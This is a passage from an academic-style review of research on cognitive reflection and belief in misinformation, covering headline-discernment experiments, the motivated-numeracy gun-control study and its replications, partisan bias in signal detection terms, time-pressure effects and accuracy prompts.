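Reflective people might do well in headline experiments because they recognise the names of reputable news outlets. Sultan and colleagues found that truth sensitivity was 0.44 higher when headlines came with their source. That comparison is mostly between separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that people use the source to judge headlines.

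Ross and colleagues removed the source from every headline in their study of false and hyperpartisan news. For the 985 participants who judged accuracy, the table shows how CRT scores correlated with the ability to tell true headlines from false ones and true headlines from hyperpartisan ones.

| | True or false, pro-Democrat | True or false, pro-Republican | True or hyperpartisan, pro-Democrat | True or hyperpartisan, pro-Republican |
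|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, Democrats | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Mechanical Turk, Republicans | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Lucid, Democrats | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Lucid, Republicans | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

All 16 correlations are positive, and only the smallest (0.08) is not statistically significant. Several are larger than the ones Pennycook and Rand reported for headlines with sources. The headline and picture contain whatever high scorers notice.

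The correlations are generally weaker in the more representative Lucid sample. Ross and colleagues point out that Lucid participants did much worse on the CRT and that their scores varied less, which makes any correlation harder to detect. In the meta-analysis, truth sensitivity was 0.60 higher on Mechanical Turk than on Lucid, nearly as large as the difference between low and high CRT scorers. Sultan and colleagues suggest this may be because some participants click through the task quickly or because others have more experience with news tasks. Estimates from Mechanical Turk may therefore exaggerate how much reflection matters in the wider population.

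People who read a full article have more information for judging it than people who read only the headline. Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The role of analytical reasoning and source credibility*, gave students 12 complete articles, half of them fake, on subjects such as health care, crime and religion. Each article stayed on the screen for at least a minute. For some students, all 12 appeared to come from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* or National Public Radio. For the others, the same articles appeared to come from True Pundit, Red State or Conservative Daily News, which students in a pilot study had rated the least credible of ten outlets. The researchers ran the experiment with 292 students, then repeated it with 357 new ones.

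Both times, students with higher CRT scores were better at identifying the fake articles and gave them lower credibility ratings. CRT scores made no difference to how students judged the real articles. Better truth sensitivity and a higher threshold would together produce this pattern, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report a further analysis in which suspicion alone did not explain it.

An article's apparent source had no effect on how accurately students judged fake articles, whatever their CRT score. In the second experiment, students with low CRT scores were better at recognising real articles when the articles seemed to come from a credible outlet. They may have relied on the outlet's name because they were not examining the text. But this result did not appear in the first experiment, and the researchers had preregistered neither experiment.

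Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that high scorers may have noticed bad grammar, odd formatting or a sensational style, although they did not test this. If so, reflection would be less useful against a competently written fake article. The study used only six fake articles, so its results could also depend on the particular articles chosen.

### Other countries and politicians' statements

The meta-analysis is entirely American. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, tested 34,286 people on claims about COVID-19. An earlier version with slightly fewer participants, *Understanding and Combatting COVID-19 Misinformation Across 16 Countries on Six Continents* (2023), found that in every country, people with a more analytic thinking style were better at telling truth from falsehood, as were those who cared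 more about accuracy.

Guess, another misinformation researcher, told Schoenberger that the paper had convinced him that the psychological mechanisms behind belief in misinformation are similar around the world. The results make it unlikely that the link is specific to Americans or their party politics. They are less conclusive about mechanisms, because the same pattern would appear if analytic people in every country were also better informed about the virus, even if reflection had no effect. The claims also all concerned one subject, on which health authorities around the world were publishing advice.

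The clearest exception is a study from Argentina by Perez Santangelo and Solovey. It was a registered report, meaning the journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data. They asked 1,353 supporters of the country's two main political coalitions to judge 30 statements by politicians, half of them false according to the fact-checking organisation Chequeado. Participants saw the politician's name and picture and had 20 seconds for each statement.

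Perez Santangelo and Solovey controlled for numeracy, age and education, and found that a CRT score one standard deviation higher went with an increase in truth sensitivity of only 0.016 (interval −0.015 to 0.046). They had decided in advance to call an effect reliable if their model gave at least a 95% probability that it was in the expected direction, but the probability was 85%. They therefore report no reliable evidence of a link, but add that the result should not be dismissed outright.

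The size of the estimate is more informative than whether it passed that test. On the same scale, the American figure is about 0.33, or 20 times as large. Even the top of the Argentine interval is only about a seventh of that, so Perez Santangelo and Solovey are unlikely to have missed an effect of the American size. For these people and these statements, CRT scores seem to have had almost no connection with truth sensitivity. High scorers were reliably but very slightly more suspicious, with a threshold 0.039 higher.

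Perez Santangelo and Solovey do not know why their result differs. They mistakenly used the original three CRT questions instead of the six they had planned, so they could not distinguish well among people with low scores. But Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also used three questions and did find a link, so the short test cannot be the whole explanation. The participants were also unusual. Their average age was 58, and some were recruited from the comment sections of news sites, where people probably follow politics closely.

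The most important difference may be the statements. Politicians have good reason to avoid claims that voters will immediately recognise as absurd, and a false statement about inflation or school funding may sound much like a true one. If high CRT scorers mainly catch implausible claims, as the original headline studies suggest, they would find few to catch among politicians' statements. This explanation predicts the study's result, but it remains a guess because the study did not measure how plausible the statements were.

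### Reflection or knowledge?

CRT scores depend on ability as well as reflection, which may explain part of the gap between the Argentine and American results. Perez Santangelo and Solovey controlled for numeracy, while Sultan and colleagues did not control for numeracy, intelligence or knowledge of the news. Sultan and colleagues' estimate of 0.66 adjusts for education, age, gender and party, but it still combines the contribution of reflection with that of any abilities and knowledge that go with it.

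Sultan and colleagues' result for age suggests that knowledge matters. Older adults usually get lower CRT scores than younger ones, yet they were better at telling true headlines from false. The researchers suggest that older adults may know more or follow the news more closely. They also warn that older people who take part in online studies are probably more used to the internet than others their age. Still, a group can evidently do well on this task without being especially reflective.

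Research on health claims provides more direct evidence. Alabri (2026) reviews the field in *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* and reports that people with low health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) are more likely to believe false claims on a wide range of health topics. The review also links cognitive reflection and numeracy to better judgment. But Alabri describes the studies without pooling them, so the review does not show how much reflection would still matter among people with equal health literacy.

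General intelligence is another possible explanation. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* mentions studies in which "need for cognition", or how much people say they enjoy thinking, had little or no consistent relation to susceptibility once researchers took general cognitive ability into account. These studies suggest that being able to think well may matter more than liking to think. They do not show that the CRT result would disappear too, because the CRT measures performance, while need for cognition is self-reported.

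Of the factors that might explain the link, researchers have often controlled only for education, and the link survives. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, people who scored high on reflection still had better discernment after the researchers controlled for age, gender, ethnicity and whether people had a college degree. But a degree is a poor measure of what someone knows about a virus or an election. Researchers could run a stronger test by measuring reflection, intelligence and knowledge of the topic in the same people, and checking whether reflection still predicted truth sensitivity among people with equal intelligence and knowledge.

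### When most news is true

Almost all of the experiments in the meta-analysis used equal numbers of true and false headlines, and the size of the high scorers' advantage depends on that mix. Suppose the low and high scorers in the first table accept true and false headlines at the same rates outside the laboratory as in it, but only 5% of the headlines they see are false. The low scorer would judge about 69% of headlines correctly and the high scorer about 74%. The high scorer's lead would shrink from 11 percentage points to about 5, because it comes mostly from doing better on false headlines. Nearly all the mistakes both made would be rejections of true headlines. In practice, people would probably become more trusting if most of what they saw was true, so these figures only illustrate how the mix of headlines matters.

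Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure. The high scorer would still believe about half as many of the false stories she came across, and believing one false story about a medicine could do more harm than doubting several true ones. The harm depends on which stories people believe and what they do as a result, which headline experiments rarely measure.

The format of the experiments also limits which false stories researchers can study. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* points out that participants can judge many headlines or short posts in one sitting, but not many long articles or videos. Longer material may be more persuasive, and a reader who stops to think about it has to evaluate a whole argument. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' 12 articles are a start, but the meta-analysis covered far more headlines.

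## Do better reasoners bend their reasoning towards their own side?

In the experiments with news headlines, people with high CRT scores usually believed fewer false stories, even stories that flattered their own party. That counts against the Motivated System 2 reasoning account, which predicts that the best reasoners will be the most partisan. But people can easily tell which party a headline about Clinton or Trump favours, so headlines may give skilled reasoners little chance to use their skill to defend their party. The best evidence for the account comes from a harder task, in which people have to do arithmetic to find out whether the data favour their side.

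### Why bias might pay

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, start from a person's incentives. One citizen's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, because her vote, purchases and arguments are too small a part of the whole, so being wrong does her no harm. But if she disagrees with the people around her, friends may stop trusting her, her community may shun her, and she may even lose work. Once opinions about the climate have become a sign of membership in her group, she is better off believing what the group believes, whatever the evidence. Kahan and colleagues call this way of reasoning "expressively rational".

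Good reasoners have the same incentive to favour their own side and are better able to act on it, so they should be the most divided. If everyone reasons this way, the public never agrees on the facts and everyone is worse off, even though each person reasoned sensibly for herself.

The theory covers only a few subjects. Americans do not divide along party lines over antibiotics or the radiation from mobile phones, and on subjects like these Kahan and colleagues expect better reasoners to be more accurate.

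A person could also avoid social disapproval by keeping quiet, or by telling her friends what they want to hear, without changing her beliefs. So the argument explains why biased reasoning might be useful, but only an experiment can show whether people reason this way.

### The gun-control experiment

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. The test included all three original CRT problems, so a high score reflected some analytic thinking as well as mathematical skill. Each participant then read about an invented study and said which conclusion its results supported. Some read about a test of a cream for skin rashes, and others read about a comparison between cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not.

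*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, a later paper on the same effect, gives an example of the gun problem. Readers are given the four counts and have to work out the percentages themselves.

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 223/298 = 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 107/128 = 84% |

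Crime went up in 223 of the cities with a ban and down in only 75, which makes the ban look harmful. Comparing the 223 with the 107 cities without a ban where crime went up gives the same impression. Both shortcuts mislead because the table contains more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one. The correct method is to compare proportions. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, so the results are better for cities with a ban.

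Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They also made a second version of each problem by swapping only the column headings. In the example, crime would then have gone down in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of the others, so the shortcuts would favour the ban and the correct method would count against it. The shortcuts therefore give supporters of gun control an unwelcome answer in the first version and a welcome one in the second, and the reverse for opponents.

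Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about a skin cream, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, but even in the top half of numeracy scores only 48% found the correct answer. The success rate reached 75% only in about the top tenth.

On the gun-ban problem, numeracy mainly helped people when the correct answer favoured their side. The table compares people who got seven numeracy questions right with people who got three. It gives estimates from the team's statistical model of how many percentage points more likely the high scorers were to solve the problem, with 95% margins of error.

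| | Correct answer suits own side | Correct answer threatens own side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

As a result, the two sides were further apart among numerate people. People whose side the correct answer favoured were more likely than their opponents to find it, by 25 percentage points at low numeracy and 45 at high numeracy.

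Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people start with a shortcut and stop if they like the answer, even if they could have done better. If they dislike the answer, they look harder, but only the numerate ones then find the correct method. On this account, numerate people correct mistakes that hurt their own side but not those that favor it.

The experiment is ingenious, but its main result is imprecise. The gap grew by 20 points with a margin of ±16, so the true growth could have been as little as 4 points. Most of the growth came from one version of the problem. In the table, numeracy widened the gap by 29 points when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and by 10 points when it was that the ban increased crime. The right-hand column also does not establish that numeracy failed to help people reach unwelcome answers, since its true advantage for Democrats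 could have been as large as 31 points.

### Repeating the experiment

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported failing to replicate the effect in a study mainly about a method for reducing bias. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, disputed whether their replication was convincing. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), count one independent team that replicated the effect (in Australia), six that did not, and three with mixed results. They put *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, in the mixed group, although other researchers cite it as a failure to replicate.

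Kahan and his co-authors suggested that the failures came from small samples of easily recruited volunteers, which may not include enough typical partisans. Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original, from a survey panel that represents the American population. One of the original authors agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough, and the study was preregistered. Each participant answered a problem about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, and the table in each problem used the original numbers.

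People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped them about as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome (estimates of 0.110 and 0.111). On gun control, the original topic, the partisan effect was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy scores and 2 points among the rest. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only taxation showed a pattern similar to the original, and that was not significant either.

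*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* gave 1,114 Democrats and Republicans problems about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. It found no significant difference between the parties on any of them, so there was no partisan bias for numeracy to increase. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* did find that people judged two invented studies in line with their own views on the climate. More numerate participants treated the two studies more equally, but it was unclear from the data whether they favoured their own view more or less.

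Partisanship therefore seems to affect how people read such tables, at least on some subjects. The claim that skill makes this bias worse rests mainly on the original study, and the replication that best met the original researchers' conditions did not support it.

### A bias in the threshold

Partisan bias could still matter a lot even if good reasoners have no more of it than anyone else. In the review article *The Psychology of Fake News* (2021), Pennycook and Rand argued against the popular idea that politics makes people fall for fake news. They pointed out that people show better discernment between true and false headlines when the headlines suit their own side, although they also believe more of those headlines overall. The psychologist Gawronski, who had helped bring signal detection theory into this research, objected that discernment does not measure myside bias, because the bias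 is a difference between people's thresholds for believing headlines that suit their side and headlines that don't.

An invented reader illustrates the objection.

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Discernment | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits her side | 80% | 35% | 45 points | 1.23 | −0.23 |
| Suits the other side | 45% | 10% | 35 points | 1.16 | +0.70 |

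Her discernment is better for headlines that suit her own side, so by Pennycook and Rand's reasoning politics has not impaired her judgment. Yet she believes 35% of the false headlines that suit her side and only 10% of those that suit the other. Her truth sensitivity is almost the same for both, but she needs less convincing to believe her own side's headlines, and her myside bias is 0.93.

Real readers show the same pattern more weakly. In the meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, readers were more inclined to call a headline true when it suited their politics (estimate 0.29, interval 0.22 to 0.37), but this match had no clear effect on their truth sensitivity (0.10, interval −0.01 to 0.20). Democrats and Republicans did not clearly differ in this. *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke, 2023) reports four preregistered experiments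 with 2,423 people that studied the two factors separately.

A study that counts only false beliefs will also miss the true news that people wrongly reject. The invented reader's most common mistake is rejecting true headlines that suit the other side, which she does 55% of the time. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, an article about work by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, reports their view that bias more often makes people doubt true news than believe false news.

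### Expectations or motives?

In their reply, *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news* (2021), Pennycook and Rand noted that Gawronski had not addressed two of their main claims. One was that reflection predicts discernment whichever side the news favours. The other, which is the main point of disagreement, was that partisan differences need not come from motivated reasoning. They had already suggested in their headline studies that the two sides may simply have different prior beliefs.

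Signal detection theory makes this more precise. Even a judge with no preference should use a lower threshold for claims that she already thinks likely. If both kinds of error are equally bad, her best threshold is

*c* = −ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / *d′*

where *p* is the probability she gives to a headline of that kind before she considers the headline itself. If *p* is 50%, the threshold is zero. If *p* is higher, the threshold is negative and she accepts such headlines readily.

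Participants in the political study by Hubeny and colleagues had an average truth sensitivity of 0.52 and an average myside bias of 0.66. Under this formula, a reader with that sensitivity would show that much bias if she expected about 54% of her own side's headlines to be true and about 46% of the other side's. This small difference is enough because the participants found the headlines hard to judge, and a sensible judge relies more on her expectations when the evidence is weak. Real readers are not ideal judges, so this does not prove that expectations cause the bias, but it does show that the size of the bias alone is not enough to infer a motive.

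The two explanations are hard to separate because expectations and loyalties develop together. Researchers can't assign people to a political party at random, and long-standing members of a party have usually absorbed years of its news. Motives may also have shaped the expectations, since someone who has dismissed every unwelcome story for ten years will sincerely expect the next one to be false.

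Expectations can affect how carefully people check the gun-control table, even though the answer depends only on the four counts. A scientist who gets a surprising result rechecks her sums, even if she has no stake in the outcome. There is a hint of this in Kahan and colleagues' data. A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to solve the problem when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. The team had not predicted this, and suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban not to work. Such people may have rechecked a table that seemed to favour the ban, even without a partisan reason to do so.

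Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of expectations from that of political identity by asking participants what they already believed about the topic. People were 6 points more likely to solve the problem when the correct answer matched those beliefs. Controlling for this reduced the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points, which suggests that expectations don't fully explain it. However, survey questions are unlikely to capture everything a person expects, and whatever they miss will look like an effect of identity.

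### Are reflective people more biased?

The Motivated System 2 reasoning account predicts that more reflective people will have more myside bias. Hubeny and colleagues looked for this link in the political study and in a second study, in which 222 people, mostly British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants favoured the vaccines and others opposed them.

CRT scores correlated with truth sensitivity at 0.30 in the political study and 0.32 in the vaccine study. Their correlations with myside bias were 0.11 and −0.12, and neither differed reliably from zero. The results were similar for actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, even though some psychologists define it as a disposition to avoid myside bias.

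In three of four comparisons in the vaccine study, myside bias predicted belief in false statements more strongly than truth sensitivity did. The researchers had expected ten of the 15 traits they measured to be related to this bias. If it protects cherished beliefs, people with low self-esteem or a strong need to belong should show more of it. If it comes from strong expectations, overconfident people should show more and intellectually humble people less. But no trait was reliably linked to myside bias in both studies, so neither explanation was well supported.

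These samples may have been too small to detect a weak link. The political study had 274 participants, so its correlation of 0.11 could reflect a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.23. Sultan and colleagues had data from more than 11,000 people, and they did find motivated reflection. The partisan effect averaged 0.29, but it was about 0.21 for people with low CRT scores and 0.37 for people with high ones, a difference of 0.16 (interval 0.09 to 0.24).

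Sultan and colleagues advise caution about this result because the effect is small. They are also puzzled that large, representative studies have not found it, and suspect that researchers are measuring different things, since some use numeracy and others use education or intelligence. Familiarity may also explain part of the partisan effect, if people have already seen more of the news that suits their side.

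A difference in consistency could produce the same estimate. Suppose low scorers form the same impressions as high scorers and use the same two thresholds, but answer more erratically. The extra noise makes both bell curves wider. Because the model measures truth sensitivity and myside bias in units of that width, both shrink by the same proportion. The actual figures fit this well. High scorers have about 1.8 times the truth sensitivity of low scorers (1.52 against 0.86) and about 1.8 times the myside bias (0.37 against 0.21), though the match is partly luck, given how wide the intervals are. The estimate can therefore be correct without anyone using reflection to defend a party.

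### Lazy and biased

Sultan and colleagues' estimates also allow a rough comparison of how much analytic thinking and partisanship matter. The table converts these estimates into percentages for a typical reader, leaving out the small and uncertain effects of partisanship on truth sensitivity.

| | True, own side | False, own side | True, other side | False, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low CRT score | 73% | 40% | 65% | 32% |
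| High CRT score | 79% | 24% | 67% | 14% |

The high scorer favours her own side slightly more than the low scorer does. She accepts 10 percentage points more of the false headlines that suit her side than of those that suit the other, compared with 8 points for the low scorer. But she believes far fewer false headlines from either side, including 24% of those that suit her own, against 40% for the low scorer. Alabri writes that greater ability can make people more susceptible to misinformation when they use it to confirm an identity. For typical political headlines, these estimates suggest the opposite, because the high scorer's better truth sensitivity far outweighs her slightly larger bias.

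The "lazy" and "biased" explanations are therefore compatible. People with low CRT scores tend to have more trouble telling true claims from false ones. Partisanship changes how much convincing people need, whatever their level of reflection. Pennycook and Rand had good evidence for the "lazy" part of "lazy, not biased", but "not biased" does not follow from it. Faragó and colleagues (2023) replied with "lazy, and biased" in the title of their study of a representative Hungarian sample.

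Hubeny and colleagues expect analytic thinking to help people who have trouble telling true claims from false ones, but to do little for people who believe a false claim because it suits their side.

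## Does making people stop and think reduce false belief?

Advice to stop and think is based on the assumption that reflective people are harder to fool because they think more. If people who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) are harder to fool only because they are more able or better informed, an extra minute of thought would not help low scorers.

Researchers can test this by comparing the same person's hurried and unhurried answers, or by randomly assigning people to a hurried or an unhurried group, so that knowledge and ability are about equal in both conditions. Most experiments reduce thinking instead of increasing it, because setting a deadline is easier than making sure someone thinks hard.

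### Two answers to the same headline

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, had one group judge each headline twice. Participants first memorised a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid, then had seven seconds to say whether the headline accurately described a real event. Remembering the dots took up working memory, which deliberate reasoning needs, and the deadline left little time to reason. Participants then gave a final answer on the same headline, with no dots and no deadline. A separate group judged each headline only once and took as long as they liked.

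In the main experiment, 1,012 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk each judged 16 political headlines. Half the headlines were false, and half favoured each party. Another 623 people judged non-political headlines.

On their second answers, people believed fewer of the false political headlines and about as many of the true ones. The odds of calling a false headline true fell by about a third, while the odds of calling a true headline true fell by about 2%. Someone who at first believed 30% of the false headlines would then believe about 23%, and someone who at first believed 70% of the true ones would still believe about 70%. People's ability to tell true from false improved somewhat more for the non-political headlines.

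According to the Motivated System 2 reasoning account, a second look should have made people more confident in headlines that suited their side and more dismissive of the rest. Bago and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants believed more of the headlines that suited their side, but the difference was about the same in their first and second answers. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the partisan difference for false headlines nearly doubled or almost disappeared.

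Asking a question twice may also lead participants to think their first answer was wrong. Bago, Rand and Pennycook, in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, raise a similar worry about research on conspiracy theories, where participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted and some studies lacked a suitable control group. The headline experiment avoids this problem because one group answered only once. Compared with that group, people answering in a hurry believed more false headlines, whichever side the headlines favoured. They also believed fewer of the true headlines that suited the other side. Time to think made people more willing to accept unwelcome facts, the opposite of what the Motivated System 2 reasoning account predicts. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference between welcome and unwelcome headlines was only just statistically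 significant (*p* = 0.035).

Second answers were no better than those of people who had answered once without hurrying. They were slightly worse for non-political headlines and for headlines that favored the other political side, apparently because people stuck to their first guess. The experiment therefore shows that hurrying makes people worse at judging headlines, but not that reconsidering a headline makes them better than they would normally be.

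It is also unclear how much of the change between the two answers reflected better truth sensitivity, which alone would have raised belief in true headlines as well as lowering belief in false ones. On the log-odds scale the researchers used, belief fell by 0.38 for false headlines and 0.02 for true ones. This equals a general drop of 0.20 in willingness to believe any headline, combined with a further drop of 0.18 for false headlines and a rise of 0.18 for true ones. About half of the fall in false belief was therefore extra suspicion of headlines in general, which the repeated question may have encouraged.

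### Time pressure without the memory task

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, measured truth sensitivity and the acceptance threshold separately, and asked about each headline's accuracy only once. They randomly assigned 760 American Democrats and Republicans to judge 32 political headlines either at their own pace or within six seconds each. The limit was mild, since people in a pilot study typically took 6.9 seconds without one. Participants earned five pence for each correct answer. The researchers had removed headlines that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong.

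People judged 72.7% of the headlines correctly without a time limit and 69.6% with one. Under the limit, truth sensitivity fell by 0.26 (interval 0.18 to 0.34), from 1.44 to 1.17, but the threshold did not clearly change. Hurried people believed more false headlines and rejected more true ones, to about the same extent. In this experiment, time to think made people more accurate without clearly making them more suspicious, which fits the idea that some of the suspicion in Bago and colleagues' study came from asking people twice.

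Time pressure had no visible effect on myside bias. Both groups were more willing to accept headlines that suited their politics, and the difference in bias between the groups was zero (interval −0.08 to 0.08), a much more precise estimate than Bago and colleagues obtained. The hurried group should have been more biased if people believed these headlines only because they had not stopped to think, and less biased if people used their thinking time to defend their side.

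One result hints at motivated reflection. Among people with no time limit, those with high CRT scores showed slightly more myside bias than those with low scores, but this pattern was not reliable among people under time pressure. Reflective people may have used the extra time to favour their own side. However, the evidence that the time limit made a difference was weak, and the pattern among people with no limit was barely distinguishable from zero.

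### Less reading or less reasoning?

A deadline limits the time for reading as well as reasoning. Bago and colleagues chose seven seconds because people in a pretest took that long on average to read a headline, so slower readers may not have finished. Someone who misses the last few words of a headline can misjudge it even if they reason well.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, limited how long people could read a news item but not how long they could take to judge it. For two weeks, 110 people received three phone notifications a day, each leading to a news item that a major outlet had just published. Some items were genuine, some were paraphrases, and the language model GPT-4 had inserted false information into others. On randomly chosen occasions, participants had only seven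 seconds to read the item.

The reading limit raised the average accuracy rating of false items by 0.22 on a five-point scale and had no clear effect on true ones. The gap between true and false items shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Participants had unlimited time to think about what they had read, so hasty reading may also explain some of the poorer judgment in the other experiments. The limit may still have hampered their thinking, because it is hard to check the details of a report you can no longer see.

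A memory task without a deadline comes closer to isolating reasoning. If deliberate reasoning protects people from false claims, filling their working memory should make them easier to fool. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, tested this with 634 people, nearly all students, at five Chilean universities. Each participant judged 16 COVID-19 headlines while holding a five-digit number in memory, and 16 others after repeating the number back.

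The memory task did burden participants, who remembered an average of 4.2 digits when they had to judge a headline first and 4.9 when they did not. But they believed 9.2% of the false headlines with the task and 8.4% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Truth sensitivity was 2.76 with the task and 2.78 without it. CRT scores still had a small correlation with truth sensitivity (0.18).

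Puebla and colleagues warn against concluding that memory load has no effect. The headlines were so easy that participants typically believed fewer than one of the eight false ones in either condition, and people may not need much reasoning to reject claims they already know are false. Participants also spent about 0.7 seconds longer on each headline during the memory task, which may have made up for the distraction. Harder headlines with a fixed time limit would be a better test. For now, there is good evidence that hurry impairs judgment, but much weaker evidence that it does so by interrupting reasoning.

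### How much of the gap between high and low scorers?

The table compares these effects with the difference between people one standard deviation below and one above the average CRT score. All figures are differences in truth sensitivity, though the one for Bago and colleagues is an approximate conversion from log-odds.

| Comparison | Difference in *d′* |
|---|---|
| Low and high CRT scorers, meta-analysis of 31 American experiments | 0.66 |
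| Low and high CRT scorers, time-pressure experiment, no limit | 0.30 |
| Six-second limit and no limit | 0.26 |
| Hurried first answer and free second answer, Bago and colleagues | about 0.2 |
| Memory task and no memory task, COVID-19 headlines | 0.02 |

The effect of the six-second limit is about 40% as large as the gap between low and high scorers in the meta-analysis. Measured by accuracy, the limit lowered performance by about 3 percentage points, while the gap in the meta-analysis was about 10. Within the time-pressure experiment, however, the limit had nearly as large an effect as a low CRT score. The CRT gap was smaller there, perhaps because the researchers used a four-question test with little arithmetic and had removed the easiest and hardest headlines.

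We can't tell from these ratios how much of the high scorers' advantage comes from thinking. A three-second limit would probably impair judgment more than a six-second one, which would raise the ratio without changing what separates high scorers from low ones. It is more informative to measure the high scorers' advantage when everyone has to hurry. If they do better because they pause to check, they should lose most of that advantage.

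High scorers on the CRT kept most of their advantage under time pressure. In the time-pressure experiment, the gap between high and low scorers was 0.30 without a limit and about 0.26 with one. The true reduction could have been as large as 0.19, so checking could still play a substantial role. Bago and colleagues found that CRT scores were more strongly related to discernment in the second answers than in the first, but the relationship was present even in the hurried answers. High scorers seem to start with better first impressions, perhaps because they know more, and to benefit further from time to think. Some people may also be able to do a quick check in six or seven seconds, which would make the first impressions look better than they are.

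### Reminding people about accuracy

In *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, Kwek, Peh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 87 articles and concluded that analytical thinking protects people when they use it to judge whether something is true. Someone with time to think before sharing a post might instead spend it thinking carefully about how funny her friends will find it.

Researchers have tried to redirect people's attention with accuracy prompts. In the usual version, participants first see a headline unrelated to the main topic and answer the question "To the best of your knowledge, is the above headline accurate?" The experimenters present this as part of a pretest. Participants then see a series of true and false headlines and say how likely they would be to share each one.

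The question gives people no extra time and no information about the later headlines. Its designers expect it to work because they think most people want to share accurate news and can often recognise it, but do not think about accuracy when they decide what to share. The question brings accuracy to mind, and people then apply the judgment they already have.

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* provides some support for this explanation. Whether a pandemic headline was true affected whether people called it accurate (a standardised difference of 0.66) much more than whether they would share it (0.12). In a second experiment with 856 Americans, the more accurate a headline had seemed to people in the first experiment, the more the prompt increased willingness to share it (a correlation of 0.76). We would expect this if participants had started to consider how true each headline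 seemed. It also suggests that a prompt would do little to stop people from sharing a false story that sounds true.

The prompt improved sharing discernment, the difference between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference rose from about 0.02 in the control group to 0.06 with the prompt. This 2.8-fold increase is large because the control group hardly distinguished between true and false headlines. The experiment measured only willingness to share, so it does not show that the prompt changed what anyone believed.

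Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the experiment with newer headlines that the original researchers had approved. Their first 701 participants showed no significant effect. Following their preregistered plan, they recruited 882 more and found a small effect in the combined sample. They did not correct for having tested the data twice, and a further analysis gave only weak evidence that the prompt worked. They also point out that the original team had predicted in its preregistration that sharing of false headlines would fall, whereas the published effect came from more sharing of true ones. In the replication, sharing of false headlines fell and sharing of true ones did not clearly change.

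Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, then pooled all 20 experiments their group had run between 2017 and 2020, including 11 not published elsewhere. Because they included every experiment and used the same analysis throughout, selective publication within the group cannot explain the result. Some experiments used other prompts, such as a short video about accuracy or a question about how important it is to share only accurate news.

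| Study | Participants | Increase in sharing discernment (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Original COVID-19 experiment | 856 | 0.039 |
| Replication, first stage | 701 | 0.005 |
| Replication, both stages | 1,583 | 0.015 |
| Pennycook and Rand, 20 experiments | 26,863 | 0.038 |

In the pooled experiments, prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10%, from 0.34 to about 0.31, and had no clear effect on willingness to share true ones. Asking about a single headline reduced sharing of false headlines by 8%. The effect on discernment was smaller in the more representative samples (0.030) than on Mechanical Turk, but still twice as large as in the replication, where the interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.027. The prompts therefore probably have a small effect, but its size is uncertain.

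The pooled effect was larger for people with high CRT scores, although the original COVID-19 experiment found no such difference. The attention account can explain the larger effect, because a reminder to consider accuracy is more useful to someone who judges accuracy well. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* notes that the surveys may not have included the "super-spreaders" who share very large amounts of misinformation, so the effect of prompts on them is unknown.

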